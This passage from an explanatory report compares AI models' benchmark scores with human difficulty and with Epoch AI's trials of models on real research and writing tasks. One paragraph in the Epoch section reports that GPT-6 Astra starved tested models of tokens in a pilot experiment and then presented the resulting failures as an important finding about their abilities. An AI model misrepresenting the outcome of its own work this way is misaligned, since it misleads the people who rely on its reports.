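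Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn the picture into words and lose details that words can't express. They also tested a version in which image generators drew the solution, for example by tracing a route through a maze. The best generator solved 18.3% of these questions and none of the mazes. Drawing should have helped a lot if putting pictures into words were the only obstacle, so the result suggests that this is at most part of the problem. However, the two versions aren't directly comparable, and image generators may have other weaknesses.

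BabyVision is also evidence against a single scale of difficulty for people and models. On the one-parameter scale from item response theory, the difficulty gap between two tests should be roughly the same for solvers of any ability. We can estimate this gap by converting a solver's score $s$ on each test to $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ and subtracting.

| | BabyVision score (%) | MMMU score (%) | BabyVision compared with MMMU |
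|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1 | 82.5 | 1.2 units easier |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7 | 92.8 | 2.6 units harder |

Different people took the two tests, and those who took MMMU knew the subject and had textbooks. Without those advantages they would have found MMMU harder, which would widen the disagreement with Gemini 3 Pro further. Human difficulty labels can therefore mislead about which of two whole exams is harder for a model, and they also match models' results on individual questions poorly.

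Larger models don't reliably avoid these weaknesses. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six visual abilities that children have by age six or seven, such as tracking and visual memory, and found that larger models weren't consistently better. On BabyVision, the smallest of four Qwen models that reason before answering scored slightly higher than one twice its size, although the two largest beat both.

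However, newer models have improved quickly on similar material. In Blind-Spots-Bench, the collection of questions that students found easy but chatbots failed, 43 questions require a model to read an image and answer in words. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 36% of these right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 67%. BabyVision's scores from late 2025 are therefore probably a poor guide to what the best models can do now. Some weaknesses remained in the 2026 tests. No model got more than 57% on counting things in pictures, though that figure is based on only 21 questions.

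Blind-Spots-Bench is weaker evidence than BabyVision about the difference between people and models, because nobody measured how well people do on it. Santelmo and colleagues acknowledge this gap, though they did remove questions that seemed too hard for people. The failures students saw when writing the questions may also overstate how hard the questions were for models. GPT-5 was already available then, and it later answered 71% of the text-only questions correctly. Some of the failures were probably bad luck or came from chatbots set to reason less.

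These results matter for expert work when the job depends on the simple skill. An electrical engineer who understands transistors can normally also follow a wire across a crowded diagram, so an exam for engineers doesn't need to test that skill. A model that answers questions about transistors correctly may not be able to follow the wire, so someone has to test that separately.

### Exams and jobs

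The most direct way to check whether exam ability carries over to work is to have models do that work. Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, tested models on its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, judged the models by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. In this first round, published in October, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks included designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles.

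Each task had a list of requirements, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Exam questions rarely allow this kind of mistake, because the examiner has already designed the experiment.

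Models that score 65% may have done less than 65% of the work because, as Hong and colleagues point out, they may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Finding and fixing their mistakes can also take up much of the time saved.

The gap with people may be smaller than the 35 missing points. Employees' first drafts also come back for revision, so a fair human baseline might be below 100%. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do lowers the average, much as HLE's entry test does. If the 11 tasks counted equally and the model had scored 100% on the dropped one, its average would have been 68%.

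Epoch ran the test again in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center, so a model can fall short of the employee standard and still match someone who is paid to do the work.

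All of this comes from one small research organisation, Epoch, whose staff chose the tasks and set the standards. A hospital or an accounting firm might get quite different results. But Epoch's work is mostly research, writing and data analysis on a computer, which should suit language models better than most jobs.

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, gives a more favourable verdict than Epoch, though the two are compatible. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He finds the remaining weaknesses harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or made-up facts. This is one experienced user's impression, but it fits the kind of mistake GPT-6 Astra made, where every step looked competent but the conclusion was wrong.

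### The case for exam scores

Exam scores can overstate how close a model is to an expert and still rank models correctly. Blind-Spots-Bench provides some of the best evidence for this, although its questions come from models' failures. Santelmo and colleagues compared models' scores on its text-only questions with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten text-only tests, including HLE. Models with a higher index generally did better on these unusual questions too. We would have little reason to expect this if exam scores reflected only memorised answers or practice with familiar formats.

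The relationship was looser for open-weight models, which tended to do worse on Blind-Spots-Bench than closed models with a similar index. Santelmo and colleagues suggest that developers may have tuned the open-weight models for the popular exams, which would raise their index more than their general ability.

Epoch's own results partly support the same view. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index. It also led GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points at Epoch's work, but the two models are nearly tied on the index, so their index scores gave little indication of that gap.

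A single number also hides differences between fields. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record in math with 170 but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. The overall ranking would therefore have misled someone choosing a model to write software.

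Small differences on the index are also unreliable. Lee gives Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Mantell and Stewart give it 166, so the same model's score can vary between sources by as much as the gap between the two leaders. Exam scores are most useful for distinguishing models that differ widely in ability. A trial on the actual work is much more informative for comparing the top few, even with only 11 tasks.
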